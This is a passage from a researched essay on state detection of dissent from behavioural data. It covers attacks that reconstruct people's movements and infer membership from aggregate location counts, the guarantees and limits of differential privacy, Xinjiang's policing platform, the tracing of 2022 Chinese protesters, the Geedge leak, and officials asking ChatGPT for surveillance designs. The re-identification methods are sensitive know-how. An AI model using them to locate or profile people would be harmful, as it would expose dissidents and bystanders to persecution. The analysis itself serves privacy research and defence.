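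The reconstructed paths gave the correct location for 73 per cent of half hours in the operator's data and 91 per cent in the app's. Someone who knew each person's two most visited places, usually home and work, could single out more than 95 per cent of the paths. Publishing the operator's counts by district rather than by mast raised accuracy to 89 per cent, because people change district less often than mast. But it also made people's paths more alike, so knowing their top two places was enough to single out only 62 per cent.

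D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, rebuilt the software and tested it on public data. It was at most 41 per cent accurate on the movements of about 40 people in Beijing. An improved version reached 54 per cent there and 32 per cent on 197 taxis in Porto. D'Silva and colleagues concluded that counts do leak information but that the original results were exaggerated. Their test was also imperfect, because the public data had long gaps and taxi drivers don't move like commuters.

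The way Xu and colleagues filled gaps in their data may explain part of the difference. For each half hour without a record, they placed the person on a straight line between known positions. The operator's customers averaged 261 records over a week of 336 half hours, so on average at least 75 half hours per person needed filling. These invented positions would be unusually easy to predict with software that assumes people move in straight lines.

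In the operator's data, accuracy also fell as the number of people grew, from 99 per cent with 1,000 people to about 50 per cent with 100,000, so the 73 per cent presumably comes from a smaller sample. Even 100,000 people spread over 8,000 masts average only about 12 per mast, and the same people stayed in the data all week. An operator with millions of customers would have hundreds of phones at each mast, with phones constantly joining and leaving the network. Reconstructing most people's paths from such counts would probably be much harder.

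### Testing whether someone is in the counts

Membership inference, which means working out whether a particular person is in the counts, is easier. Being in the counts reveals little if they cover a whole city. But *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro, 2017) gives the example of counts that track Alzheimer's patients, where being included reveals a diagnosis. Mobilewalla would have created a similar risk if it had published hourly counts of where the George Floyd protesters went after the marches.

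Pyrgelis and colleagues used about a month of data from London's transport authority and San Francisco taxis. They imagined an attacker who knows the movements of the target and some other people. The attacker assembles many groups from these people, half of which include the target, and trains software to detect from a group's counts whether the target is in it. The attacker then applies the software to the published counts. For groups of 100, the attack achieved an AUC of up to 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5.

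*A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (Guan, Cretu and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can infer whether someone's data is included in published location counts without having detailed movements for many other people, which a company could argue outsiders rarely have. The attack is trained on artificial people generated from the counts, which show which places and hours are busy and how active people are. In tests on groups of 1,000 people from a set of call records, it achieved an AUC of at least 0.99 when the attacker knew all of the target's visits.

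This is less surprising given how thinly the data spread these people. About 500 areas and 720 hours gave some 360,000 counts for 1,000 people, and many of the counts were zero. If the target's phone made an entry at a place and hour where the published count is zero, the target can't be in the group. Publishing only counts above five reduced the AUC to below 0.55, but it also removed 99 per cent of the nonzero counts.

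Guan and colleagues included each target in half of the test groups. The police might face similar odds with a named suspect, but if they tested every resident of a city, the base rate would be far lower and most matches would probably be wrong.

### How the guarantee works

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect what a publisher releases. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, defines it as follows:

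Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

Here K is the partly random procedure that turns data into a published result, D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and S is any set of possible results. The privacy budget, ε, limits how much the probability of a result in S can differ between D and D′. With a budget of 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.1 times as likely with someone's data as without them. With a budget of 1 the limit is about 2.7 times, and with a budget of 10 it is about 22,000 times.

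Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a woman is in a dataset. After seeing a result with a privacy budget of 0.1, the analyst can be at most 52.5 per cent sure. A budget of 1 raises the limit to 73 per cent, and a budget of 10 raises it to 99.995 per cent. These limits hold whatever the analyst knows about everyone else, which is differential privacy's main advantage over older methods such as removing names.

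Publishers usually provide the guarantee by adding a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The chance of adding a number close to x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b), where b is the scale of the noise. If one person can change a count by one, removing that person shifts the distribution of results by one. This changes the chance of any result by a factor of at most e^(1/b), so a scale of 1/ε gives exactly the required limit. If one person can change several counts by a total of Δ, the scale has to be Δ/ε. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 times the scale.

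Budgets add up when a publisher releases several results about the same people. Two results with a budget of 1 each have a combined budget of 2, because the two limits multiply. Dwork warns that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy", so a publisher has to answer fewer questions or answer them less accurately.

The guarantee is also weaker for groups, which *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) lists as a basic property. Removing one person from a dataset can change the chance of a result by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing the eight people above the bakery one at a time can change it by up to e^(8ε). For k people, the factor is e^(kε), the same as for one person with a budget k times as large. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) applies the same rule when one person replaces another, counting the replacement as a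 change of two people.

With a budget of 1, a result could therefore be nearly 3,000 times as likely with the eight people in the data as without them. To give the whole group the protection that one person has at that budget, the publisher would have to cut the budget to 0.125 and add eight times as much noise. Protection must weaken somewhat for larger groups if the data are to be useful, because a city's population is also a group, and a result that hid every group equally well would reveal nothing about the city.

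### A meeting of forty people

Suppose 40 people, each with a phone, meet for an hour in a hall that is otherwise empty. The phone operator publishes hourly counts for the small area around the hall, with a privacy budget of 1. Whether the meeting is visible in the counts depends on how much of each person's data that budget covers.

If the budget covers a single published count, each person can change it by only one. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the published figure will probably be between 38 and 42, which makes the meeting obvious. Even the count for a meeting of eight would be more than five standard deviations above zero.

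If the budget covers a person's whole week, the noise must be much larger, because each phone can appear in 168 hourly counts. Its standard deviation rises to about 238, so 40 extra phones make no noticeable difference.

Both calculations use the central version of differential privacy, in which one organisation collects the true data and adds noise before publishing. In the local version, each phone randomises its own answer before sending it. Suppose 10,000 phones report whether they are in the hall. Each gives the true answer with a probability of 73 per cent and the opposite answer otherwise, which meets a privacy budget of 1. If the hall is empty, about 2,689 phones will report that they are there. With 40 people in the hall, the expected count rises to about 2,708, but the actual count typically varies by about 44 by chance.

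An analyst can correct for the false answers, but the resulting estimate of attendance has a standard deviation of about 96. The University of Washington's *Lecture 26 differential privacy* approximates the variance as n/ε², where n is the number of phones, which gives a standard deviation of 100 here. The local version needs more noise than the central version for the same count because every phone adds its own noise.

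| What a budget of 1 covers | Standard deviation of the noise | Size of the 40-person meeting, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One count, central version | 1.4 | 28 |
| One person's day of 24 hourly counts, central version | 34 | 1.2 |
| One person's week of 168 hourly counts, central version | 238 | 0.17 |
| One count from 10,000 phones, local version | 96 | 0.42 |

An operator could reduce the noise by limiting how many counts each person can affect. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, by the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, describes a method that randomly keeps a fixed number of each person's contributions and drops the rest. If the operator kept ten of each phone's 168 hourly entries, the noise would fall to about 14. But on average only 2.4 of the 40 phones would appear in the count for the meeting, so the meeting would be as well hidden as before. The method is more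 useful when most people affect only a few counts.

Noise protects a regular meeting less well than a single one. If the group met every week and the operator started a new budget each day, the average count would be three standard deviations above zero after about seven weeks. With a new budget each week, this would take about six years. For a meeting of eight people, it would take about three years with a daily budget and 150 years with a weekly one. The guarantee for each person also weakens over that time, because a weekly budget of 1 adds up to 52 in a year.

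The empty hall also makes the meeting unusually easy to detect. In the district around the bakery, the ordinary movement of phones would hide one meeting of 40 even without added noise. Most of the protection that the eight above the bakery have from published counts therefore comes from the movement of their neighbours' phones. A demonstration of 20,000 people, by contrast, would be 84 standard deviations above even the weekly noise.

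### A dispute over Google's trip data

In 2019, a team that included Google employees published a study of cities using the movements of 300 million Google Maps users. The data gave the number of people who travelled from one area to another each week. Google added Laplace noise to these counts, with a privacy budget of 0.66, and removed counts below 100. The team wrote that even an attacker who knew everyone else's data could become at most 16 percentage points more certain that a person was in the dataset, going from 50 to 66 per cent.

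Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022) pointed out in *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice* that this limit would hold only if each person made a single trip. They calculated that someone who made 70 different trips in a week would have a total budget of 46.2, which would grow to about 2,402 over a year. They also simulated an attacker with phone records for everybody except the target. With three trips, the attacker could tell 70.5 per cent of the time whether the target was in the data. For one of the researchers, who had made 32 different trips in a week, the figure was 95.4 per cent.

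Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022), who wrote the original study, answered in *Reply to: On the difficulty of achieving differential privacy in practice*. They agreed that they should have been more specific about the 16 per cent limit, which applied to whether someone had made a particular trip in a particular week, not to whether that person was in the dataset. They added that their areas of about 1.3 square kilometres would probably merge some of the researcher's 32 trips. They also called an attacker with perfect knowledge of everybody else unrealistic, and maintained that the data were "anonymous for all practical purposes".

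Houssiau and colleagues had already conceded that such an attacker was probably unrealistic when a company shares data with trusted researchers. The two sides therefore disagree more about what Google could promise than about the danger. A budget of 46.2 provides almost no formal guarantee, but neither side showed that a real attacker could find anyone in the data. Removing small counts would also have hidden 40 people's journeys to a meeting, unless many others made the same trip that week.

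Guan and colleagues tested a more realistic attacker, who had no records of other people. With a privacy budget of 1 for each visit to a place, the attack achieved an AUC above 0.9. On the phone records, it achieved 0.84 when the attacker knew only a tenth of the target's visits. With a budget of 1 for each person's day, the AUC fell below 0.55. Protecting single visits or trips can therefore leave people exposed, though the groups in these tests contained 1,000 people, compared with Google's 300 million.

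### The budgets that companies use

Published privacy budgets are hard to compare without knowing what each one covers. Guan and colleagues cite budgets for Facebook and Apple that look very different from Google's.

| Data | Published budget | What it covers | Total if budgets simply add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links shared on Facebook | 0.45 | One action by a user | 45 for 100 actions |
| Google Maps trips | 0.66 | One route in one week | 46.2 for 70 routes in a week |
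| Apple's data from iPhones | 2 to 16 | One person's day | 14 to 112 for a week |

Facebook's privacy budget is the smallest, but a heavy user of the site could have a larger total than someone whose phone reports to Apple for a week. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* reports that Facebook's researchers protected single actions because protecting whole users would have required significantly more noise. They also calculated the weaker guarantee for a whole user, which depends on how active that user has been.

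Many organisations publish less than this. Khavkin and Toch (2025), in *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis*, found that privacy budgets vary more widely in industry than in academic research, and that companies disclose too little about them. In March 2025, the US standards agency NIST issued guidelines to help organisations judge privacy claims, such as a vendor's promise that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone. NIST noted that the field still lacked standards.

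Researchers have also begun to collect the details in one place. Desfontaines maintains *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, whose main section includes only projects that disclose both the privacy budget and what it covers. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan built a prototype register of 21 real deployments for *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025), and OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* describes the public version that followed. According to Harvard's engineering school, the public version includes deployments by Apple, Microsoft and South Korea's statistics office. The organisations report their own details, so a register makes their claims easier to compare but does not verify them.

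### Facts about populations

Even a very small budget lets an analyst learn how a population behaves. Dwork illustrates this with a study that finds smoking causes cancer. Mary, a smoker, then has to pay more for insurance. This would have happened even if she had stayed out of the study, so her participation did not cause the harm. The finding may also help her by persuading her to stop smoking. Differential privacy protects Mary from the consequences of being in the data, but not from the conclusions researchers draw from the data.

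Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues defended this distinction in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) during a dispute over the US census. Kenny and colleagues had used census data to predict people's ethnicity from their surnames and addresses. Their predictions for 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina were about as accurate with differentially private data as with the older census data, and they concluded that the new system might not provide universal privacy protection.

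Bun and colleagues replied that the predictions used general patterns linking names, places and ethnicity, and did not reveal anyone's census answers. If a woman moved across the country, her predicted ethnicity could change even though her actual ethnicity had not. They wrote that to treat such a prediction as a violation "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

They are right about what differential privacy promises, but what it permits can still harm people. Suppose published counts show that most phones in one district stayed at home during a compulsory loyalty rally. The police might then treat everyone from that district as disloyal, including people who attended and people who don't own phones. Like Mary, the residents would suffer whether or not their own data were in the counts. This supports the repression view.

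Differential privacy protects small groups more than large ones. According to the University of Washington lecture, it hides small groups' contributions by design, which is a fairness problem because statistics may overlook minorities. The same effect helps a secret opposition group. It could also limit what software learns from private data. A modest amount of noise might hide a pattern found in only seven couriers, but it would not hide a link between shopping and politics that appears in millions of people's purchases.

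### Protecting groups and people with close ties

Critics have also questioned whether differential privacy protects people whose behaviour is closely connected. *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an attack on data from Gowalla, a social network where people shared their locations. The attack combined differentially private query answers with information about users' friendships to infer a user's sensitive location.

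The eight people above the bakery could face the same problem. If an analyst knows that they always meet as a group, removing one member's data does little to hide where that member is on Thursday evenings, because the other seven are still in the counts. This still exposes the eighth member, but on Dwork's reasoning it is not a failure of differential privacy, because the analyst could have drawn the same conclusion if that member's data had never been included.

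In 2012, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proposed a more general framework called Pufferfish. The publisher specifies which facts must stay secret and what an attacker might already believe about the data, including ties between people. The publisher then adds enough noise to make the possible versions of those facts hard to tell apart. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) describes a related idea, inferential privacy, which accounts for any correlation between the people in a dataset.

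In *Attribute Privacy* (2020), Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings applied Pufferfish to facts about whole groups. One version of their guarantee protects a property of the people in a particular dataset, such as the share of an operator's customers who avoided a rally. A stronger version also protects the corresponding property of the population those customers came from. For this version, the researchers model how strongly the protected property affects the figures to be published, and add noise in proportion.

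Such guarantees could hide a discontented district, but if avoiding rallies strongly affects evening travel, the noise needed to hide that avoidance would also make the counts less useful for planning buses. The publisher must also decide in advance which facts to protect and make realistic assumptions about how the data arise. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) notes that attribute privacy does not directly limit how accurately an attacker can infer such a fact from a trained model. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) nevertheless suggests that attribute privacy could help enforce privacy policies in advertising, the source of much of the location data that governments buy.

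Kifer and Machanavajjhala later co-wrote *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which calls it "problematic" to treat everything learned from data as a privacy violation, including the fact that smoking causes cancer. Researchers on both sides therefore accept that some facts about populations should be public. The harder question is who decides which facts to protect. A government looking for its opponents is unlikely to protect the location of discontented districts.

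### Who holds the original records

The guarantee covers only the results a publisher releases. Dwork states that analysts must accept that "raw data can never be accessed directly", and the definition itself rules out such access. An official who could read the original file could see an entry that would be impossible without a particular person's data, and no finite privacy budget allows one person's data to make an impossible result possible.

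The central version therefore depends on an organisation that can keep the original records from the state. If the state owns the operator, can demand its files or seizes its computers, noise in the published counts does not protect those records. The operator could publish counts with a privacy budget of 0.01 and still give the police every customer's movements.

The local version offers some protection even then, because the true answers never leave the phones. In the earlier example, police who seized all 10,000 answers would find about 2,708 phones that had reported being in the hall, of which only about 29 had been there. But if the phones randomised their answers afresh each week, regular attendance would gradually show. Over 20 weeks, the phone of someone who always attended would report being in the hall about 15 times on average, compared with about five for someone who never went.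 Each phone's total budget would have risen to 20.

Local differential privacy also can't cover most of the records discussed here. A phone network has to know which mast a phone is using in order to connect its calls, and a bank has to know who paid whom. They can delete records sooner, but they can't randomise them at the source and still provide the service.

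## Documented use in China

The most detailed public record of a state searching behavioural data for signs of disloyalty is from China. It comes mostly from leaked files, a police app that outside experts reverse-engineered, and people the police contacted. These sources show a good deal about what officials wanted their systems to do, but much less about how accurate the systems were.

### The Xinjiang platform

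About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, in north-western China. The government tightened its control there after riots in 2009 and a series of deadly attacks from 2013 onwards, and by 2019 it was holding up to a million people in "political education" camps. The police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which they had deployed by June 2017, to help choose whom to investigate.

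According to *China* (2018), Human Rights Watch's first account of the platform, the system's data sources include street cameras, some with face recognition, and devices that collect the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints supply number plates and identity card numbers. The platform also draws on records of car ownership, health, family planning, banking and court cases. Officials who visit people at home add details such as how often someone prays, or whether someone who isn't a teacher owns a lot of books.

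The authorities file all this data under each person's national identity number, so they don't need to re-identify anyone. Data brokers have no such common key and have to improvise one from advertising identifiers.

To find out which behaviour the platform flags, Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that officers use to communicate with it. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineered the November 2017 version, and Human Rights Watch published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The researchers had no password, so they saw the app's forms and code but no real alerts.

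One form lists 36 types of person for special attention. Some are religious, such as people who went on pilgrimage to Mecca without permission or collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". Others have no obvious connection with religion or politics, such as people who rarely use their front door or have given up smartphones, and households that use an abnormal amount of electricity. The app also lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and Skype.

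An alert about unusual electricity use gives the officer the dates and the meter reading. The officer visits the household and picks an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances, building work, farming, or tools with no reasonable domestic use. The officer then records whether the police should investigate further. Similar alerts go out when a phone drops off the network, or when the person buying petrol for a car is not its registered owner. The platform can detect the petrol mismatch because drivers must swipe their identity cards at petrol stations.

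The menu of possible reasons why an identity card has stopped showing up includes "subjected to political education". The platform could apparently send officers to look for someone the state had already detained, which suggests that it lacked some of the government's own records.

Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials from government agencies and state companies to visit and watch families in Xinjiang. Officers are supposed to act on a new list of names the same day, and the app scores them on how well they complete their tasks.

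### Written rules and learned models

Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform appears to work through simple if-then rules. For example, if a car's driver is not its owner, an officer receives an instruction to investigate. ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, instead describes the platform as powered by artificial intelligence. It quotes James Mulvenon, an expert on Chinese government documents, as saying that the platform uses machine learning and substitutes AI for human judgement.

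Human Rights Watch has the better evidence on this point, because its experts read the app's code, while Mulvenon interpreted leaked instructions to officials. But no outsider has examined the central system, and Human Rights Watch says it is unclear how much that system uses more advanced algorithms. An alert for "abnormal" electricity use could come from a fixed limit or from a statistical model of each household.

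The app uses face-recognition software from the Chinese company Face++ to check people against their identity photographs, and some of the cameras recognise faces in the street. These learned models identify people, but officials seem to decide who counts as suspicious mainly through rules they wrote themselves.

More ambitious methods were also being developed. Researchers connected with the platform's manufacturer and the Xinjiang police published an article on predicting how threatening people are from their patterns of electricity use. The two organisations also helped set up a laboratory in 2017, and Human Rights Watch infers from its research topics that it was meant to predict people's everyday behaviour and resistance. Human Rights Watch found no evidence showing whether the police used the results.

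Jonas and Harper's objection about the lack of examples does not apply to written rules, such as one against giving up smartphones, because these rules do not require examples. However, they can find only behaviour that officials already distrust.

A long list of rules also catches many people. If each of the 36 types applied to a random 1 per cent of the population, about 30 per cent of people would match at least one. Real categories overlap, which would reduce the total, but many probably cover far more than 1 per cent. A state using rules like these might well detain some of the eight people above the bakery, perhaps for switching off their phones, without learning that they met on Thursdays.

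### The Aksu list

In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked spreadsheet listing more than 2,000 people detained in part of Xinjiang's Aksu prefecture between mid-2016 and late 2018. An anonymous source had sent the list to Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as close relatives, and two specialists judged the document authentic. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) reports that the platform had apparently flagged the people on the list, and that officials then assessed them and sent them to camps.

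Officials recorded a reason for each detention, usually in a sentence or two. The platform had flagged most of the detainees for their relationships, their communications, or for travelling or staying with someone the authorities already suspected. Other reasons included studying the Quran without permission, "switching off their phone repeatedly", being born after the 1980s, and being "generally untrustworthy". The reason recorded for one woman was that she had made one visit to the city of Kashgar and spent one night in Hotan, both in 2013.

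Another woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms T, had "links to sensitive countries". The entry recorded four calls from a foreign number in March 2017 and the length of each to the second. When the researchers rang the number, Ms T's sister answered.

Judged on this evidence, the platform's precision depends on whom the police were looking for. The government said that it was targeting terrorists and other criminals. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about 10 per cent of the people on the list, but did not accuse any of them of committing, supporting or plotting violence. They accused only about one in five of this group, or about 40 people (2 per cent of the whole list), of downloading or sharing forbidden extremist material. The others were related to somebody who had done so, or to somebody detained for terrorism or extremism.

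If the target was people planning violence, the list therefore records no correct flags, though the police may have had evidence that they left out of such short entries. If the target was anyone who broke one of the rules, precision may have been nearly perfect, because Ms T had received four calls from abroad. That precision is a poor measure of how well the system detected dissent, because the officials who wrote the rules also decided what counted as disloyalty, and no independent evidence could have proved them wrong.

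The spreadsheet lists only people whom officials detained, so it cannot show how many of the platform's flags officials rejected or how many real opponents the platform missed.

### What officers did with the flags

ICIJ obtained classified police bulletins, one of which covers about a week in June 2017, when the platform produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons" in southern Xinjiang. The Irish Times' *China Cables*, which draws on the same bulletin, gives a fuller breakdown of what happened to the people named.

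| Outcome | People | Share of names |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the camps | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Detained as criminal suspects | 706 | 2.9% |
| Police could not yet deal with them | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Not accounted for in these figures | 419 | 1.7% |

Even if officers cleared all 419 people in the last row, they cleared fewer than one in 50 of the people flagged. European officials who check matches from airline passenger screening reject about four in five. This difference is little guide to the quality of the two systems, because the Chinese instructions told officers to detain people unless they could rule out suspicion. Such a check removes hardly any false alarms, so the high detention rate is not evidence that the flags were right.

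The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication" and said the camps were vocational training centres. Mulvenon and other experts judged the documents genuine.

An official who helped run the platform described another source of error to Human Rights Watch in 2019. He said officers at first arrested people who had shared terrorist videos, taken part in riots, or given money to or received money from a banned group. Later, each area had a quota of arrests to fill, so officers began detaining drunkards, people who argued with neighbours and people they considered lazy, and accused them of extremism. Software trained on those arrests would learn to associate such behaviour with extremism.

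The same official said that officers later stopped checking alerts properly because there were too many. When the platform lost track of a villager, they would ask him whether he had been working in his fields and hadn't gone anywhere. If he said yes, they recorded that all was well. Jonas and Harper had predicted that false leads would overwhelm investigators, and in this account they did. But this happened only after two years of mass arrests, and the authorities did not abandon the platform. By 2020 other officials were using its data to vet applicants for police jobs and to choose people for work programmes.

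The platform is the strongest evidence in this record for the repression view. The authorities used crude rules to detain people on a huge scale and did not need to distinguish opponents from bystanders. The platform is weak evidence for the capability view, because nothing in the files shows that it was used to discover a hidden political group. The Xinjiang police publicised only two crimes that the platform had helped them solve, a petty theft and an illegal financial transaction.

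### Tracing the protesters of November 2022

In late November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against the government's strict Covid rules. Within days, police were calling participants and visiting them at home. The police used tracing systems they had already deployed, and they knew where and when the protests had taken place.

The clearest account of phone tracking comes from a man named Zhang in *How China's police used phones and faces to track protesters*, a New York Times report reprinted in Deccan Herald. He wore a balaclava and goggles to a protest in Beijing, and changed his jacket to lose plain-clothes officers who seemed to be following him. The police rang the next day and told him his phone had been in the area. Twenty minutes later three officers were at his door, although he had not told them where he lived.

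Another Beijing protester, Wang, took off his mask for part of the evening. Two days later, the police called to tell him that face recognition had identified him. The police also used informants, but the report does not include the number of protesters they identified by each method.

The police themselves told both men how they had found them, and they had reasons not to be frank. Crediting technology could protect an informant or frighten other people who carry phones. But other accounts make phone tracking plausible. A lawyer, Wang Shengsheng, had taken more than 20 calls from protesters or from friends and relatives of people in detention. According to an AFP report carried by Channels TV (2022), she said that many callers from Beijing had only walked past the protest and could not understand why the police had contacted them. Cameras could have recorded them too, but relying on records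 of every phone in the area would produce this kind of mistake.

Wang Shengsheng thought the Beijing police might have used phone scanners at the site, or the Covid health codes that passengers had to scan in taxis. In other cities, the police seemed to have relied on cameras and face recognition. She admitted nobody outside the police knew exactly how they had done it.

Phone operators' records are another possible source. In *China fights lockdown protests by targeting smartphones* (Yang, 2022), Lokman Tsui, a fellow at Citizen Lab, said the police could simply ask operators which phones had connected to which mast. He said this could be imprecise, but would suit a force that wanted to intimidate protesters rather than convict them.

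Most of the phones on a mast's list could belong to bystanders. The city-centre mast described earlier normally serves 5,000 of one operator's phones. If 1,000 people protested nearby and 400 of them used that operator, only about 7 per cent of the 5,400 phones on the list would belong to protesters. A street scanner covers a much smaller area, so its list would contain fewer bystanders, but it would still include the phone of anyone who walked past.

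Combining phone scanners with cameras can help attach a name to a face. The New York Times' *A Surveillance Net Blankets China’s Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers* (2019) describes police installing four cameras and two phone scanners at the gates of a housing complex in Zhengzhou three years before the protests. The software behind them tried to work out which phone belonged to which face. To avoid being identified, a protester might then have to both wear a mask and leave their phone at home. Neither the phone record nor the camera record would show whether a person had come to protest or was there for another reason.

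The consequences were milder than in Xinjiang. Most of the detentions Wang Shengsheng heard about lasted less than 24 hours, and the police usually made people promise not to protest again. Zhang said he was "terrified" and expected that it would now be very hard to mobilise people. Yaqiu Wang, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, told Yang that some people might never demonstrate again but others might become "real activists".

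### The Geedge Networks documents

Chinese companies have also tried to build systems that predict dissent. In September 2025, a large collection of files leaked from Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of the software that China uses to censor the internet. Geedge has deployed its censorship products, but the predictive systems described in the files were still under development.

Benson and Goldstein studied minutes and progress reports from Geedge's research teams. The company wanted to combine each person's internet traffic, location history and social ties in a single profile. Its researchers explored whether large language models could interpret this material, and discussed linking people's physical movements to their online activity in real time. The aim was to profile people deemed "harmful" and anticipate what they might do next and with whom. The Indian broadcaster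 NDTV, relaying a New York Times report, adds that the online activity included the films people watched and the books they read.

This is the closest known attempt to build what the capability view describes. It would apply both association inference and disposition inference to behavioural traces. The most recent leaked documents, from 2024, suggest that the work had run into trouble. The researchers complained of "GPU limitations", meaning a shortage of the specialised chips that train and run large AI models. The United States had banned exports of the most advanced ones to China in October 2022. The American chip company Nvidia then designed slower versions for the Chinese market, including one that Geedge used, but a second ban in October 2023 covered those too.

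Geedge responded partly by looking for more efficient ways to adapt language models on the chips it had. It also returned to knowledge graphs, an older technique that stores facts as links between people, places and things. Investigators can use a knowledge graph to quickly find who shares an address with a known suspect, for example, but it is less suited to predicting what someone will do next. Geedge therefore seems to have shifted somewhat from prediction back towards looking up recorded facts.

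Benson and Goldstein attribute the change largely to the chip shortage, and they argue for stricter US export controls to give democratic countries time to prepare. Their explanation is plausible, since Geedge's researchers mentioned the shortage. But the researchers may also have found that language models did the job badly, in which case more chips would not have solved the problem. Benson and Goldstein accept that China will find workarounds. They also report that the US government has since relaxed the controls, and that the Chinese government blocked its own firms' orders because it wanted to promote Chinese chips.

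Nobody has published a test of how well Geedge's profiles predicted anything. The documents are also about two years old, a long time in AI, so they are a poor guide to what the company can do now.

Other research supports the authenticity of the leak. Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026), in *Geedge Cases*, extracted nearly 7 million website domains from the files and checked them from five locations. They found that censors were blocking about 319,000 of them, 94 per cent of which were missing from the two lists that researchers most often use. The files evidently contain real information about censorship, but this does not support the predictive claims, because blocking websites is a different task from predicting who will become a dissident.

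### Proposals that officials took to ChatGPT

OpenAI has found several users in China asking ChatGPT for help with surveillance plans. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes one user, probably connected to a government body, who wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were travelling. The user did not define "high-risk" or ask for help building the system, and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built or used it.

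The system would not need advanced technology, because airlines and border agencies already match passengers' names against lists. Any judgement that a passenger was disloyal would have been made earlier, by whoever put them on the police list, perhaps because the passenger was Uyghur and had a relative abroad.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a similar case. A group of users whose language suggested links to China's public security system asked ChatGPT to assess the risks from protests, petitioners and crowd movements in Shanghai. They also asked for a concept for an AI system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send out warnings. ChatGPT produced about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data. Like the earlier case, the system was only a proposal and would begin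 with people the authorities were already watching.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose reports appear to cover work already under way. The reports described hundreds of staff using thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models to harass critics of the government. Most of these critics were well-known dissidents, so the operation did not need software to discover their opinions.

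These cases are probably only a small part of what Chinese agencies do with AI. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, and an agency with a serious project would be more likely to run a Chinese model on its own computers, where OpenAI could not see it. OpenAI also uses the cases to argue for "democratic AI" led by American companies, which gives it a reason to publicise them.

| System | Status | What the search starts from |
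|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang platform | Deployed | Rules written by officials |
| Tracing of the 2022 protesters | Deployed | A known place and time |
| Geedge's behavioural prediction | Under development in 2024 | Profiles of people deemed "harmful" |
| Warning model for Uyghur travel | Proposed; use unconfirmed | Police records |
| Monitoring of "key persons" online | Proposed | People already under watch |

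### Whether surveillance has reduced unrest

Three academic studies help in assessing what this surveillance achieves. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), which shares its title with the study of censorship described earlier, the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman examined police purchases of face-recognition software. They found that local governments bought more of it after unrest in their area, and that unrest then declined.

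Unrest might have declined anyway, so the economists also compared how unrest changed with the weather in different places. People are more likely to protest on fine days, but fine weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more of the software. This is fairly good evidence that the purchases helped to suppress protest, but how they did so is unclear. The software may have helped the police to find protesters, or people may have stayed at home because they knew about the cameras. The economists counted unrest from news reports, which could become rarer if the same local governments were tightening censorship.

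Xu Xu, a political scientist, studied an earlier generation of technology in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021). Chinese counties adopted digital surveillance systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had them with changes in those that did not. After adoption, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public services. Xu argues that a government that can identify its determined opponents has less need to use public services to win everyone else's support.

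That explanation supports a modest version of the capability view, in which surveillance gives rulers useful information about individuals. But the arrests could also have risen because counties with bigger security budgets employed more police. And the number of arrested activists does not show how many the authorities discovered through surveillance, or how many innocent people they investigated.

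Minxin Pei, another political scientist, argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that the Communist Party's organisation and informants contribute more to the success of China's surveillance than technology does. The Party reaches into workplaces, universities and neighbourhoods, and Pei estimates that roughly 1 per cent of the population are informants. The evidence from Xinjiang and from the 2022 protests fits his argument. The Xinjiang platform depended on hundreds of thousands of home visits, and police in the cities where people protested used informants as well as phone data and facial recognition.

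An informant could also be the greatest danger to a group like the eight above the bakery. If each of them has 50 friends and acquaintances, together they know up to 400 people, about four of whom would be informants by Pei's estimate. Any of these informants might hear about the campaign, which doesn't appear in phone mast data, and could give the police a name from which to start searching the records.

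## Documented use in other countries

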